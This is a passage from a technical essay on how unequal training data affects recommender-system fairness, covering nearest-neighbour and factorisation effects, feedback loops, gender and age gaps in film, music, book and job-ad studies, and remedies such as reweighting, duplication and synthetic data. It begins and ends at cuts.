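Nearest-neighbour methods have no embeddings to run out of, but they need similar people. Return to the film that ninety people rate 4 and ten rate 2, and suppose that the system averages the ratings of the 50 users most similar to the person in question. Suppose also that it judges similarity perfectly. Someone in the minority has only nine fellow members, so the other 41 neighbours come from the majority, and the prediction is

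$$\frac{9\times 2 + 41\times 4}{50} = 3.64$$

This is hardly better than the 3.8 that everyone received before. For someone in the majority, all 50 neighbours gave the film 4 stars, and the prediction is exactly right.

Using nine neighbours would solve the problem in this example, but only because everyone has rated the film. In MovieLens 1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings, the average user has rated about 4.5% of the films. At that rate, a film would have an average of 0.4 ratings from the nine other members of a minority user's group, compared with 4 from the 89 other members of a majority user's group.

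Giving more weight to the most similar users reduces the damage if the system can identify them. It calculates similarity from the items two users have both rated, which may be very few. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that a user may get poor recommendations because their tastes are unusual, or because there is too little data to show whom they resemble. More ratings from that user would help if the problem is too little data, but if their tastes are unusual, the system needs data from more people like them.

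### Embeddings with little to learn from

An item's embedding changes during training mainly in response to the people who chose it. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) analyses Bayesian personalised ranking, a common method that trains a model to score the items a user chose above those they did not. Under this method, the expected size of an item's update is directly proportional to its popularity, so an item with three interactions moves about a hundredth as much as one with 300.

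Regularisation, the part of the objective that discourages large numbers, makes this worse. Simplify the embeddings to single numbers, and suppose that $n$ users whose embeddings are all 1 have chosen an item. The correct score is 1 for each of them. Training then picks the item embedding $q$ that minimises

$$n\,(1-q)^2 + \lambda q^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 10$, an item that 300 people chose gets a score of 0.97, and an item that three people chose gets 0.23. The rare item will sit far down the list even if its fans are equally keen. These scores assume that the penalty counts once per item. If it counts once per rating, both scores shrink in the same proportion, but the rare item's embedding is still estimated from three people's behaviour and may be wrong in any direction.

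A model can also recommend an item to the wrong users if the item's embedding is badly placed. *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail* (2019) describes earlier work on *folding*, in which unevenly spread ratings lead a model to place unrelated users and items close together. Users with short histories can also be misplaced, such as Eve, who has only one rating in the earlier table.

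### An experiment that separates two kinds of imbalance

Yao and Huang's course simulation shows how much unequal data can worsen recommendations even when students rate courses honestly. They generated 400 students' ratings of 300 courses, with and without population imbalance and observation bias. Some courses tended to appeal to women, some to men, and some were in science and engineering (STEM).

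| Type of student | Share of students when unequal | Chance of liking women's / STEM / men's courses | Chance of rating them when biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who do not enjoy STEM | 40% | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 10% | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 40% | 0.2 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Men who do not enjoy STEM | 10% | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.5 / 0.35 |

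In the balanced versions, each type made up 25% of the students, and all students rated courses of every kind with probability 0.4. Yao and Huang trained a standard matrix factorisation model with two-dimensional embeddings on each of the four combinations of settings and averaged the results over five runs.

All four error-based measures of unfairness, along with overall prediction error, were lowest with balanced data, higher with biased rating, higher again with unequal groups, and highest with both. The difference between women's and men's average predicted scores rose sharply when rating was biased but barely changed when groups were unequal, so a researcher who tracked only that difference would have missed the more harmful imbalance.

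In further runs with both imbalances, value unfairness, the gap between women's and men's signed errors, averaged 0.65. Ratings were either +1 or −1, and the true average was 0.6 for courses that a type of student tended to like and −0.6 for the others. The gap in errors was more than half the 1.2-point distance between a liked course and a disliked one.

The women's and men's courses are mirror images of each other, so two dimensions are enough to represent the average tastes of all four types exactly. A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot explain the result. A more likely reason is that unequal groups make one pattern much stronger than the other, and the model learns strong patterns first. Yao and Huang's table of preferences allows a rough check, assuming that every student rates every course and the model has learned only the strongest pattern. With equal groups, the model predicts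 that women who enjoy STEM will rate STEM courses 0, a neutral rating. With unequal groups, it predicts about −0.2, when the truth is 0.6, because the strongest pattern represents these women as a weaker version of the women who do not enjoy STEM.

*Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2020) made a similar separation on the item side, using 15 synthetic datasets in which a minority of providers had varying shares of the catalogue and of the interactions. The share of relevance that the model gave to the minority's items depended on the difference between those two shares.

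### When recommendations become the next training data

Chen and colleagues describe how, in a running service, users' behaviour supplies the data that train the model, and the model's recommendations influence what users do next. This *feedback loop* can make a small initial bias grow with each cycle.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a simple formula for popularity. Suppose the record holds $D$ ratings, and the rated items have an average popularity of $\bar P$. Users then accept $K$ recommendations whose average popularity is higher by $\theta$. The new average is

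$$\bar P_{\text{new}} = \bar P + \frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

For example, suppose there are a million ratings and 50,000 accepted recommendations. If the recommended items have on average 400 more ratings each than the items already on record, one round raises the average by 19 ratings. The rise continues only if the system keeps recommending items more popular than those on record, which the formula assumes.

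To see how recommendations affect different groups, the researchers simulated 20 rounds of recommendations on MovieLens 1M. The dataset contains 753,769 ratings from 4,331 men and 246,440 from 1,709 women, so women are 28% of the users and supply 25% of the ratings. In each round, they trained a recommender on 80% of the data and produced a list for every user. They then picked items from each list at random, favouring those near the top, and added them to the user's history with estimated ratings.

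The experiment used a nearest-neighbour method, a factorisation model and a recommender that suggests the most popular films. With all three, the recommended items became more popular over the rounds. Men's and women's histories, compared by film genre, grew more alike. Women's histories changed more than men's, moving towards the original average of all users, which men's ratings dominated.

The simulation's design makes some of this drift unavoidable. A simulated user's chance of accepting a film depends only on its place in the list, so nobody turns down a recommendation because it doesn't suit them. The women also began with shorter histories, averaging about 144 ratings compared with 174 for the men, and adding the same number of films changes a shorter history more. The simulation shows how a feedback loop can pull a minority towards the majority, but the speed of the drift is a poor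 guide to how fast real viewers' histories would change, because real viewers can ignore films they dislike.

The feedback loop can also create under-representation when members of a group leave. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulation of a platform with two groups of users, where a newcomer replaces each user who leaves. One group fell to 8.9% of users and stayed there, although it was not under-represented at the start.

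Feedback loops have different effects in different systems. In a simulated online shop, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that each customer bought a wider range of products over time, while overall sales became concentrated on fewer products. Only some of the recommenders made customers more alike.

Model size also affects recommendation quality. Ohsaka and Togashi hid half of each user's interactions, had models recommend 50 items per user, and added the recommendations that matched hidden interactions to the training data for the next round. Models with longer embeddings uncovered more of the hidden interactions, especially across a wider range of items. On film data, models with 128 or 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round but better in later rounds. A standard test covers only the first round, so someone relying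 on it would have wrongly picked the 64-dimension model.

Researchers rarely test remedies for feedback loops over several rounds of retraining or in a live experiment. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers for methods that address these loops and found only 24 that put one through either kind of test.

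## Do smaller groups always get worse recommendations?

Smaller groups often get worse recommendations, but there are plenty of exceptions, and some gaps that seem to result from group size have other causes.

Most of this work uses public datasets in which some groups are much smaller than others. According to Ungruh (2025), women are about 31% of the users in LFM-2b, a large set of listening records from Last.fm, which is close to their share in MovieLens 1M. Users under 18 make up 8% of LFM-2b and 4% of MovieLens 1M. If smaller groups always got worse recommendations, women and users under 18 would get worse recommendations in both datasets, whatever the algorithm.

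### Films and music

An early comparison, *The demographics of cool*, gave some support to the idea that smaller groups get worse recommendations. Several collaborative filtering methods were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups, which raised the methods' average scores without any extra benefit for other users. Anyone choosing a method by its average score would therefore have preferred these methods.

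The study most often cited on this question is the fuller version of that work, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018). Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues trained collaborative filtering algorithms on film ratings from MovieLens 1M and listening records from Last.fm, then averaged NDCG separately for women and men and for each age band. Quality differed between women and men by more than chance would explain, and in some cases between age groups too. The direction of the gap varied, and they reported that the differences "sometimes, but not always, correlate with the size of the user group".

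They also found that these gaps interact in a complicated way with popularity bias in the test. Most of the interactions held back for testing involve popular items, so a system scores higher in an offline test when it recommends them. Its recommendations for a group can therefore score well partly because that group likes popular items.

One obvious explanation for a gender gap is that men supply more data each. Men in MovieLens 1M do have longer histories on average, and long histories are easier to predict from. An analysis notebook from Boise State University, where Ekstrand worked, shows how to test this on the MovieLens data. It averages each user's NDCG over all the algorithms and fits a line that predicts quality from the number of ratings $n_u$ in the user's history:

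$$\sqrt{\text{NDCG}_u} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n_u$$

Because of the logarithm, going from 20 ratings to 200 has the same effect on the prediction as going from 200 to 2,000. Squaring the prediction gives the expected NDCG for a user with that many ratings, and subtracting this from the user's actual NDCG leaves the part that history length does not explain. That remainder would average about zero for both genders if history length explained the whole gap, but it was higher on average for men. Differences between age groups also remained after the adjustment.

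The adjustment probably understates the remaining gender gap. Men have longer histories and the line does not account for gender, so it attributes part of any real advantage for men to history length.

Ekstrand and colleagues also resampled the training data to include equal numbers of women and men. This made the quality gap substantially smaller, according to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a monograph that Ekstrand co-wrote. The gender make-up of the data therefore contributed to the gap, even though the length of individual histories did not account for it.

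That result needs some care, because the gap could narrow even if women's recommendations didn't change. Matching the number of women in MovieLens 1M without duplicating anyone means leaving out at least 60% of the men, and men's recommendations may get worse with so much less data. The monograph describes discarding data as a questionable way to build a real system but a useful way to narrow down causes.

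### Activity, popularity and taste

*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou et al., 2021) reproduced the 2018 study and extended it. Recommendations were worse for women than for men and grew steadily worse with age. Users from countries with more people in the data got better recommendations. The study also used age bins with equal numbers of users, which guards against reading too much into a very small bin. The amount of training data still differs by age, since a bin of older users may have to span decades to hold as many people as one that covers a few years of early adulthood.

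Total usage and the popularity of what people consumed both strongly predicted recommendation quality, and both varied between demographic groups. This can be consistent with the earlier finding about history length, because a feature can matter a great deal for individuals and still explain little of the difference between groups. Suppose that doubling the number of ratings raises a user's NDCG by 0.03. Someone with 800 ratings would then score 0.09 higher than someone with 100. But the average man in MovieLens 1M has only about 21% more ratings than the average woman, which at the same rate would raise NDCG by about 0.008.

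Item popularity could explain why smaller groups don't always get worse recommendations. A small group whose members mostly like popular items benefits from everyone else's data on those items, while a larger group with scattered interests benefits less from other people's data.

Researchers have proposed other features too. *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020) considers three: the number of ratings, how far a user's ratings depart from other people's ratings of the same items, and how varied the ratings are. For variety it uses entropy,

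$$E_u = -\sum_{v} D_u(v)\,\log D_u(v)$$

where $D_u(v)$ is the fraction of user $u$'s ratings that have the value $v$. Someone who gives everything five stars has an entropy of 0, and someone who uses all five values equally often has the maximum, 2.32 with logarithms to base 2. The five-star user may have rated hundreds of films, but those ratings reveal nothing about which ones they preferred.

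In most datasets, it is hard to tell whether users get poor recommendations because their taste is unusual or because there is little data on them. Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, included datasets in which every user had rated every item. In one, 2,513 people had rated a set of face portraits. In another, 14,116 people had rated all 100 jokes in the Jester collection. Differences in recommendation quality between these users cannot come from how many items they rated.

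Two features of a user's taste explained the differences better than features from earlier research: how similar it was to other people's on average, and how much that similarity varied from person to person. The variation matters because an average can hide good matches. Suppose one user's ratings correlate at 0.3 with everyone else's. Another user's correlate at 0.9 with a fifth of users' ratings and at 0.15 with the rest, which also averages 0.3. A nearest-neighbour method can find excellent neighbours for the second user but only mediocre ones for the first.

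Analytis and Hager call the overall pattern a mainstream-taste bias, which explains both halves of the 2018 result. A demographic minority gets poor recommendations when its tastes differ from the majority's and too few of its members agree with one another, but a group can be small without meeting either condition. In the comparison of fairness methods mentioned earlier, Boratto and colleagues even found cases where the majority got the worse recommendations.

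### Women authors

For the items being recommended, the answer depends on which records one counts. In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2019) combined six public datasets to follow author gender from library catalogues to readers' histories and then to recommendations. The reading data included 189 million interactions from the book site GoodReads, 22.5 million ratings from Amazon and 1.1 million interactions from the reading community BookCrossing. Data on authors' gender came from an international directory that libraries maintain.

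Women wrote a larger share of the books that people rated than of published books overall, which the researchers estimated from Library of Congress records. On GoodReads, the interactions from which a recommender would learn were split nearly evenly between books by women and books by men.

This makes it hard to choose a target. A system that matched the catalogue would recommend fewer books by women than GoodReads users already choose. Ekstrand and Kluver did not say which share was right, and they noted that the data could not show whether women were over- or under-represented.

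Individual readers varied widely around the average, so the researchers looked at personal lists as well as the overall share of books by women. If one reader's history is 80% books by women and another's is 20%, a system that gives both a half-and-half list gets the overall share right but ignores both readers' habits. Several of the algorithms they tested did reflect much of each reader's tendency, so people who rated more books by women were recommended more of them.

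The algorithms still differed in the overall balance of their lists. According to Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020), an earlier version of the study, published in 2018, showed that nearest-neighbour methods roughly reproduced the balance in readers' histories, while matrix factorisation favoured books by men. They asked a similar question about musicians and got a somewhat different answer.

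### Women musicians

Shakespeare and colleagues used two collections of listening records from Last.fm and looked up the artists in MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia. They classified each band by the gender of most of its members and dropped bands with a tie. They could identify the gender of only 27% of artists in one collection and 31% in the other. The shares below cover only those artists.

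| Women's share of | LFM-1b | LFM-360k |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28% | 25% |
| Artists | 18% | 17% |
| The most-played fifth of artists | 16% | 13% |
| All other artists | 18% | 18% |

Users' listening favoured male artists at least as much as the catalogue did. For about 80% of users, women made up less than a fifth of the artists they played. Female users played more female artists than male users did, but they still played far more men than women.

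To see whether recommenders widened the imbalance, Shakespeare and colleagues used a measure called *bias disparity*. It is the relative change between an artist group's share of users' histories, $p_{\text{in}}$, and its share of their recommendations, $p_{\text{out}}$:

$$BD = \frac{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}}}$$

If music by women makes up 15% of a user group's listening but 12% of its recommendations, women's bias disparity is −0.20. Men's share rises from 85% to 88%, a bias disparity of only +0.035. The same three-percentage-point change is proportionally larger for the smaller group, and this matters to musicians because women lose a fifth of the recommendations they would get if recommendations matched listening.

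Every algorithm in the main test gave women artists a smaller share of recommendations than their share of listening. A recommender that suggests the most popular artists was the worst, as expected given women's low share of the most-played artists. A nearest-neighbour method and a version of matrix factorisation distorted the shares least, by similar amounts.

The researchers then tested the reverse case by selecting users for whom more than 60% of the artists they played were women, which left only 100 users in one collection and 400 in the other. For these users, the recommendations over-represented women. Matrix factorisation stayed closest to the gender balance of the users' own listening, while the nearest-neighbour method exaggerated whichever preference was in the majority.

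This reversed test is good evidence that the algorithms amplify the dominant preference in the data, whichever gender it favours. It is also a reason not to blame a whole family of algorithms, because matrix factorisation leaned towards men in the study of books but was the most faithful method in the reversed test on music.

However, the personalised methods chose five artists for each user from ten that the researchers had held back from that user's own history. The experiment therefore measures how the methods rank artists a listener already plays, and provides little evidence about whether they would introduce new listeners to women musicians.

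### Job advertisements

Job advertising is a common example of a system that serves women badly. The system may have learned from records in which men did most of the clicking. But an advertisement also has to win an auction, and the auction can produce a gap between men and women even without skewed data.

In 2019, Ali and colleagues studied how Facebook delivers advertisements. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, advertisements reached racial and gender groups unequally even when the advertiser wanted an even spread, for example so that people of all genders would see a job opening. The monograph attributes this to the platform's attempts to show people relevant advertisements, combined with the workings of the market. Only the platform's judgement of relevance depends on what it has learned from users' behaviour.

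A made-up auction shows the effect of the market alone. Suppose the platform has equal amounts of data on women and men and correctly predicts that both are equally likely to click on a job advertisement. Other advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a thousand views by women cost $10 and a thousand by men cost $5. An employer has $1,000 to spend.

If the platform buys as many views as it can, it shows the advertisement only to men, as long as there are enough of them, and gets 200,000 views. If it splits the money evenly, it buys 50,000 views by women and 100,000 by men, so women make up only a third of the audience. To reach both groups equally, it must spend about $667 on women and $333 on men, which buys about 66,700 views by each group.

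Collecting more data on women would not change these figures because the predictions were already correct, so the remedy has to change the bidding. According to the monograph, Nasr and Tschantz (2020) describe bidding strategies that let an advertiser aim for a fair distribution of its ads even when the platform does not provide one.

The auction also makes evidence from real campaigns harder to interpret. Biased predictions, different prices, or both could produce an unequal audience, and the audience figures alone are not enough to identify the cause. An investigator would need to know the price of each view and the platform's estimate of how likely each person was to click.

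Equal audiences would not guarantee fairness either, because vacancies differ in pay. The monograph points out that a system might satisfy women and men equally while showing women lower-paid jobs on average.

### How to tell imbalance from other causes

Two groups can be equally happy with their recommendations and still behave differently, for instance if one clicks more readily or browses for longer. A gap in clicks may therefore reflect clicking habits rather than the quality of the recommendations. Researchers can discover this through interviews or surveys, but not by enlarging the training set.

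The next step is to compare users or searches that are otherwise similar. The regression on history length does this for activity, and matching is a more flexible method. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes a 2017 study of a search engine by Mehrotra and colleagues. They found that the system satisfied older users better than younger ones on every measure they used, and that results also differed between genders. Both gaps shrank almost to zero when they compared searches of similar type and difficulty.

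Younger people were less satisfied mainly because they made searches that the system handled badly. The original gap was still harmful, since they were getting worse results, and the finding shows engineers which searches to improve. Matching throws away every search with no counterpart in the other group, so it will miss the problem if the system fails mostly on things that only younger people look for.

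Equalising group sizes tests the effect of imbalance more directly, and the results can differ by attribute. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) examined recommenders built on language models and measured how often a suitable item appeared among the top ten. Balancing the fine-tuning data by age narrowed the gap between age groups, and overall quality held up. Balancing it by gender lowered overall quality and widened the gap between women and men from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. The prompts in these comparisons did not mention the user's age or gender. A shortage of examples is therefore a plausible cause of the age gap but a poor explanation for the gender gap.

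Watching each group's quality separately makes the test more informative. Suppose a system trained on 4,000 men and 1,000 women scores an NDCG of 0.25 for men and 0.20 for women. An engineer retrains it on 1,000 of each, keeping all the women. These are some of the possible results:

| Men's NDCG | Women's NDCG | Likely cause of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Men had more data to learn from |
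| 0.22 | 0.22 | More data for men, and men's tastes crowding out women's |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Something other than the number of users |

The quality gap vanishes in both of the first two rows, but women benefit only in the second. The engineer should repeat the test with several random samples of men, because a single sample may be unusual.

The engineer can also train the model on 250, 500 and 1,000 women, keeping the number of men fixed, and plot women's NDCG against the number of women. If women's NDCG is still rising at 1,000, more data from women should help. If it has levelled off below the men's, the cause is probably something else, perhaps a model too small to represent women's tastes or poor information about the items they like.

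*Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2022) gives an example of the last kind. A music service may serve listeners in one region badly because its descriptions of their songs are poor. The service could correct the descriptions. Collecting more listening records would be a less direct remedy, and making recommendations worse for everyone else would close the gap without helping anyone.

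## What does balancing the training data achieve?

Re-balancing the training data gives a small group more influence on what the model learns. This helps when the model has to compromise between groups, but it adds no information about tastes that nobody recorded. When researchers gave women's data extra weight in a music dataset and a film dataset, the gap between women and men barely narrowed in one and grew in the other.

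### Equal weights in the 90/10 example

The basic options are to drop some of the majority's data, to repeat the minority's data, or to give each example a weight in the training objective. Return to the film that ninety people rate 4 and ten rate 2, where a model that can make only one prediction chooses 3.8. Weighting by inverse group share gives each member of group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\, n_g}$$

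where $N$ is the number of users, $G$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ is the size of the group. Each of the ninety gets a weight of 0.56 and each of the ten gets a weight of 5, so both groups' weights add up to 50:

$$L(x) = 50\,(4-x)^2 + 50\,(2-x)^2$$

The best prediction is now 3.0, which gives everyone the same squared error.

An engineer can also balance the data only partly. The table shows the effect of giving each minority rating more weight relative to each majority rating.

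| Relative weight of a minority rating | Prediction | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tripling the weight cuts the minority's error by 0.99 and adds only 0.09 to the average error. Going from there to full equality cuts the minority's error by another 1.25 but adds another 0.55 to the average.

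Including each minority rating nine times has the same effect as giving it a relative weight of 9. Dropping eighty of the majority's ratings, much as Ekstrand and colleagues dropped men's data, also gives a prediction of 3.0, but it wastes information. If individual ratings vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1 star, the weighted prediction will typically be off by about 0.17 stars, compared with 0.22 after dropping data.

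### Why equal weights can fail

Giving minority users more weight in training changes nothing if the model can already tell the two groups apart. Otherwise, it may make the model serve the minority instead of the majority. In the earlier example, ninety people like only film A, ten like only film B, and each embedding is a single number. Without weights, the model fits the majority. If each minority user counts nine times, fitting either group leaves an error of 90. With a slightly larger weight, the model fits the minority and predicts 0 for both films for the other ninety people.

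Repeating ratings also adds no new information. Using nine copies of each of the ten minority ratings gives no better an estimate of the group's average than using each rating once, whereas adding eighty new ratings from other members of the group would cut the typical error by about two-thirds. Training also counts each copy as a separate rating, so the model may fit the quirks of those ten people too closely.

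Finally, equal amounts of data do not make two groups equally easy to predict. Suppose one group's ratings vary around the best possible prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, and the other's with a standard deviation of 1 star. The mean squared error cannot fall below 0.25 for the first group or 1 for the second, however many ratings each group supplies.

### Repeating women's listening histories

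Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, tested repetition on records from the music site Last.fm. Their main test used 4,415 women, 15,557 men and about 100,000 randomly chosen tracks. They trained six recommenders on 60% of the users, first without balancing and then with women's whole listening histories duplicated until the training set held as many women as men. Each woman's history then appeared about three and a half times on average.

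Balancing the numbers of women and men raised women's share of the interactions from about 16% to 40%. The share stayed below half because the average woman had listened to 101 of the tracks and the average man to 153.

The test users were not in the training data, so the copies could improve recommendations for a woman in the test only by changing what a model had learned about the tracks. Each model received 80% of a test user's tracks and predicted the rest. The table shows NDCG for lists of ten tracks. SLIM learns how strongly each track in a user's history should count towards recommending each other track. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it.

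| Recommender | Men, before → after | Women, before → after | Men's lead, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | 0.045 → 0.044 | 0.049 → 0.051 | −0.004 → −0.007 |
| Nearest neighbours (items) | 0.313 → 0.304 | 0.259 → 0.250 | 0.054 → 0.054 |
| Bayesian personalised ranking | 0.129 → 0.124 | 0.117 → 0.116 | 0.012 → 0.008 |
| Matrix factorisation (Hu and colleagues' method) | 0.251 → 0.248 | 0.205 → 0.204 | 0.046 → 0.044 |
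| SLIM | 0.378 → 0.372 | 0.315 → 0.312 | 0.063 → 0.060 |
| Autoencoder | 0.197 → 0.188 | 0.173 → 0.166 | 0.024 → 0.023 |

The gap between men's and women's recommendations narrowed in four of the five personalised models, and the researchers describe the effect on fairness as "slight improvements". But women's recommendations got slightly worse in all five models, and the gap narrowed in four because men's got worse by more.

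Adding copies of women's histories improved recommendations for women only with the recommender that suggests the most popular tracks. It offers everyone the same list, much like the single prediction in the 90/10 example, so the extra copies shift that list towards women's tastes. This recommender already served women slightly better than men, so the change widened the gap.

Melchiorre and colleagues repeated the experiment on an older Last.fm dataset with 50,578 users. The gaps again changed by 0.003 or less in the personalised models. This time, women gained in one of them, matrix factorisation, where their NDCG rose from 0.189 to 0.192.

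The length of the list affected the gap between men and women far more than copying women's histories did. With SLIM trained on the original data, lists of ten contained 35.1% of the maximum possible hits for men and 29.9% for women, while lists of fifty contained 33.2% and 33.0%. One likely reason is that the test held back a fifth of each user's tracks, or about 31 for the average man and 20 for the average woman. A user with more held-back tracks has more chances of a hit in a short list, and copying histories in the training data cannot change that advantage.

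The study also asks whether a recommender *compounds* the imbalance in the data. If $b_g$ is group $g$'s share of the users, the group's share of all the recommendation quality is

$$c_g = \frac{\sum_{u \in g} \text{NDCG}_u}{\sum_{\text{all } u} \text{NDCG}_u}$$

and the *compounding factor* measures how far the two sets of shares differ:

$$\text{CompFct} = \sum_g b_g \log_2 \frac{b_g}{c_g}$$

Women were 22.1% of the users but received 19.2% of the total NDCG from SLIM, which gives a compounding factor of 0.004. The copying changed neither women's share of NDCG nor the compounding factor. Under matrix factorisation, women's share of NDCG rose from 18.8% to 18.9%.

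Despite its name, the compounding factor cannot establish that the model worsened an imbalance in the data. A group's share $c_g$ equals $b_g$ multiplied by the group's average NDCG and divided by everyone's average. The compounding factor is therefore zero exactly when the quality gap is zero, and it measures the same gap on another scale. It would be just as large if women's recommendations were worse for a reason unrelated to how many women are in the data.

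### Balancing the examples for a language model

A recommender built on a language model learns from written examples, so engineers can balance those instead. For the balancing test in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on MovieLens 1M. They kept 4,995 users who had given at least 22 films four or five stars. Each training example listed up to ten films that a user had liked, and the model had to name up to ten that they liked next.

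The original data had 20 examples per user, 99,900 in all. Balancing kept the total fixed and gave each group half of the examples, so the extra examples for women replaced examples for men. The hit rate in the table is the share of users whose one held-back film appeared among ten recommendations.

| Fine-tuning data | Hit rate | Gender gap (points) | Age gap (points) | Examples per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
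| Original | 12.47% | 0.45 | 0.69 | 20 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 | – | 36.3 per woman, 13.8 per man |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | – | 0.38 | 23.2 if 35 or over, 17.6 if younger |
| Original plus facts about films | 12.24% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 20 |

Balancing by gender not only widened the gap but also made the model more sensitive to stated gender. When the researchers added "male" or "female" to otherwise identical prompts, the two lists of recommendations overlapped less than they had before balancing.

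One plausible reason is the size of this correction. A woman with the minimum of 22 liked films has 20 left for training after the researchers set aside one for validation and one for testing. Thirty-six examples drawn from the same 20 films overlap heavily, while each man contributes fewer examples than before. Balancing by age is a milder test of the same idea because the age groups were closer in size and needed a much smaller change.

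These gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. With one held-back film per user, the gap in hit rate between 1,375 women and 3,620 men has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so neither 0.45 nor 1.21 is clearly different from zero. If men's hit rate had stayed the same, a different result for about ten women would account for the change between the two gaps. The age gaps have a similar margin of error. The researchers also trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

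The drop in the overall hit rate is firmer evidence, since it means about 57 fewer hits. But changing the format of film titles had a larger effect. Writing "Matrix, The", as in the original dataset, rather than "The Matrix" raised the hit rate from 10.67% to 12.47%.

In the last row of the table, the model was also trained on 7,683 questions and answers about films' genres and plots. This adds information about films without repeating a few people's histories or removing any of women's or men's examples. Both gaps were smaller and the hit rate fell only slightly, but the same uncertainty applies.

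### Adding invented users

An engineer can also leave the real data unchanged and add fake users whose ratings push the model towards fairer predictions. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, call these ratings *antidote data*. They adapted the idea from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds fake ratings to corrupt a recommender.

In matrix factorisation, a fake user can influence real users through the items they both rate. In the earlier example, only three people chose an item, and the model's score for it was $n/(n+\lambda)$, or 3/13 ≈ 0.23 with $\lambda = 10$. If seven fake users with the same taste also chose the item, its score for the three real fans would rise to 10/20 = 0.5.

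Rastegarpanah and colleagues do not choose the ratings by hand. Their procedure searches for them:

1. Choose a number of fake users and give them starting ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
3. Measure unfairness on the predictions for real users only.
4. Calculate how a small change in each fake rating would alter that unfairness, by way of the embeddings.
5. Adjust the fake ratings to reduce it, cut off any that fall outside the permitted range, and return to step 2.

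The measure of unfairness can be anything that varies smoothly with the predictions, such as the variance of prediction error between groups. Rastegarpanah and colleagues found that adding about 1% more users typically improved fairness, or reduced the polarisation of predicted ratings, by about 50%.

That is a large effect for so few users, but a fake user can rate every item. In MovieLens 1M, where the average person has rated about 4.5% of the films, a fake user who rated them all would supply as many ratings as about 22 real people. Adding 1% more users could therefore add about 22% more ratings.

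The method leaves the real data and the training algorithm unchanged, and someone outside the company could supply the ratings. However, the full procedure requires detailed knowledge of the recommender, and measuring unfairness between groups requires knowing each real user's group.

Few researchers have taken this approach. Vassøy and Langseth's survey of methods for fairness to users included only three papers on altering the training data. Its criteria included a formal method and a test of the resulting fairness. One of the three was the antidote study. In another, Fang and colleagues (2022) also trained fake users, but they targeted independence and Yao and Huang's error measures.

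### Adding invented interactions

Engineers can instead add fake interactions to real users' data. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Data Augmentation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023) assume that each preference in one group has a counterpart in the other. If a woman clicked on a film, their method gives a man a fake click on a similar film, and vice versa. It does the same for films that people did not click on. Training alternates between improving the fake data and updating the recommender, and the engineer does not have to choose a fairness measure in advance.

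They motivate the method with a comparison on MovieLens data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.13 between the films that women and men had clicked on. It was 0.48 to 0.49 between the films that two recommenders correctly suggested to women and to men in lists of 20. The researchers conclude that the recommenders amplify the difference between the groups. But part of the increase may be chance, because correct suggestions are much rarer than training clicks and small counts vary more. The divergence fell to 0.42–0.43 for lists of 50, which contain more correct suggestions.

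The method's weak point is its assumption that the groups have matching preferences. In MovieLens, women rate musicals higher than men do, and fake clicks that even out such a difference teach the model false preferences for both groups. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that the random noise used to create the fake data distorts preferences further. It concludes that the method substantially lowers recommendation quality for a limited gain in fairness, whereas Chen, Hong and colleagues reported that the method outperformed the alternatives on two datasets.

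The source of the invented data also matters. To improve recommendations of unpopular products, *SimAug* (2025) compares two ways of finding similar products to add. Using embeddings from a recommender trained on the imbalanced data widened the gap in recommendation quality between popular and unpopular products, since that recommender had learned little about the unpopular ones. Using the products' text descriptions generally improved recommendations of both, with larger gains for unpopular products. Like the questions and answers about films, the descriptions supply information that the interaction data lacks.

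### Balancing the steps of a random walk

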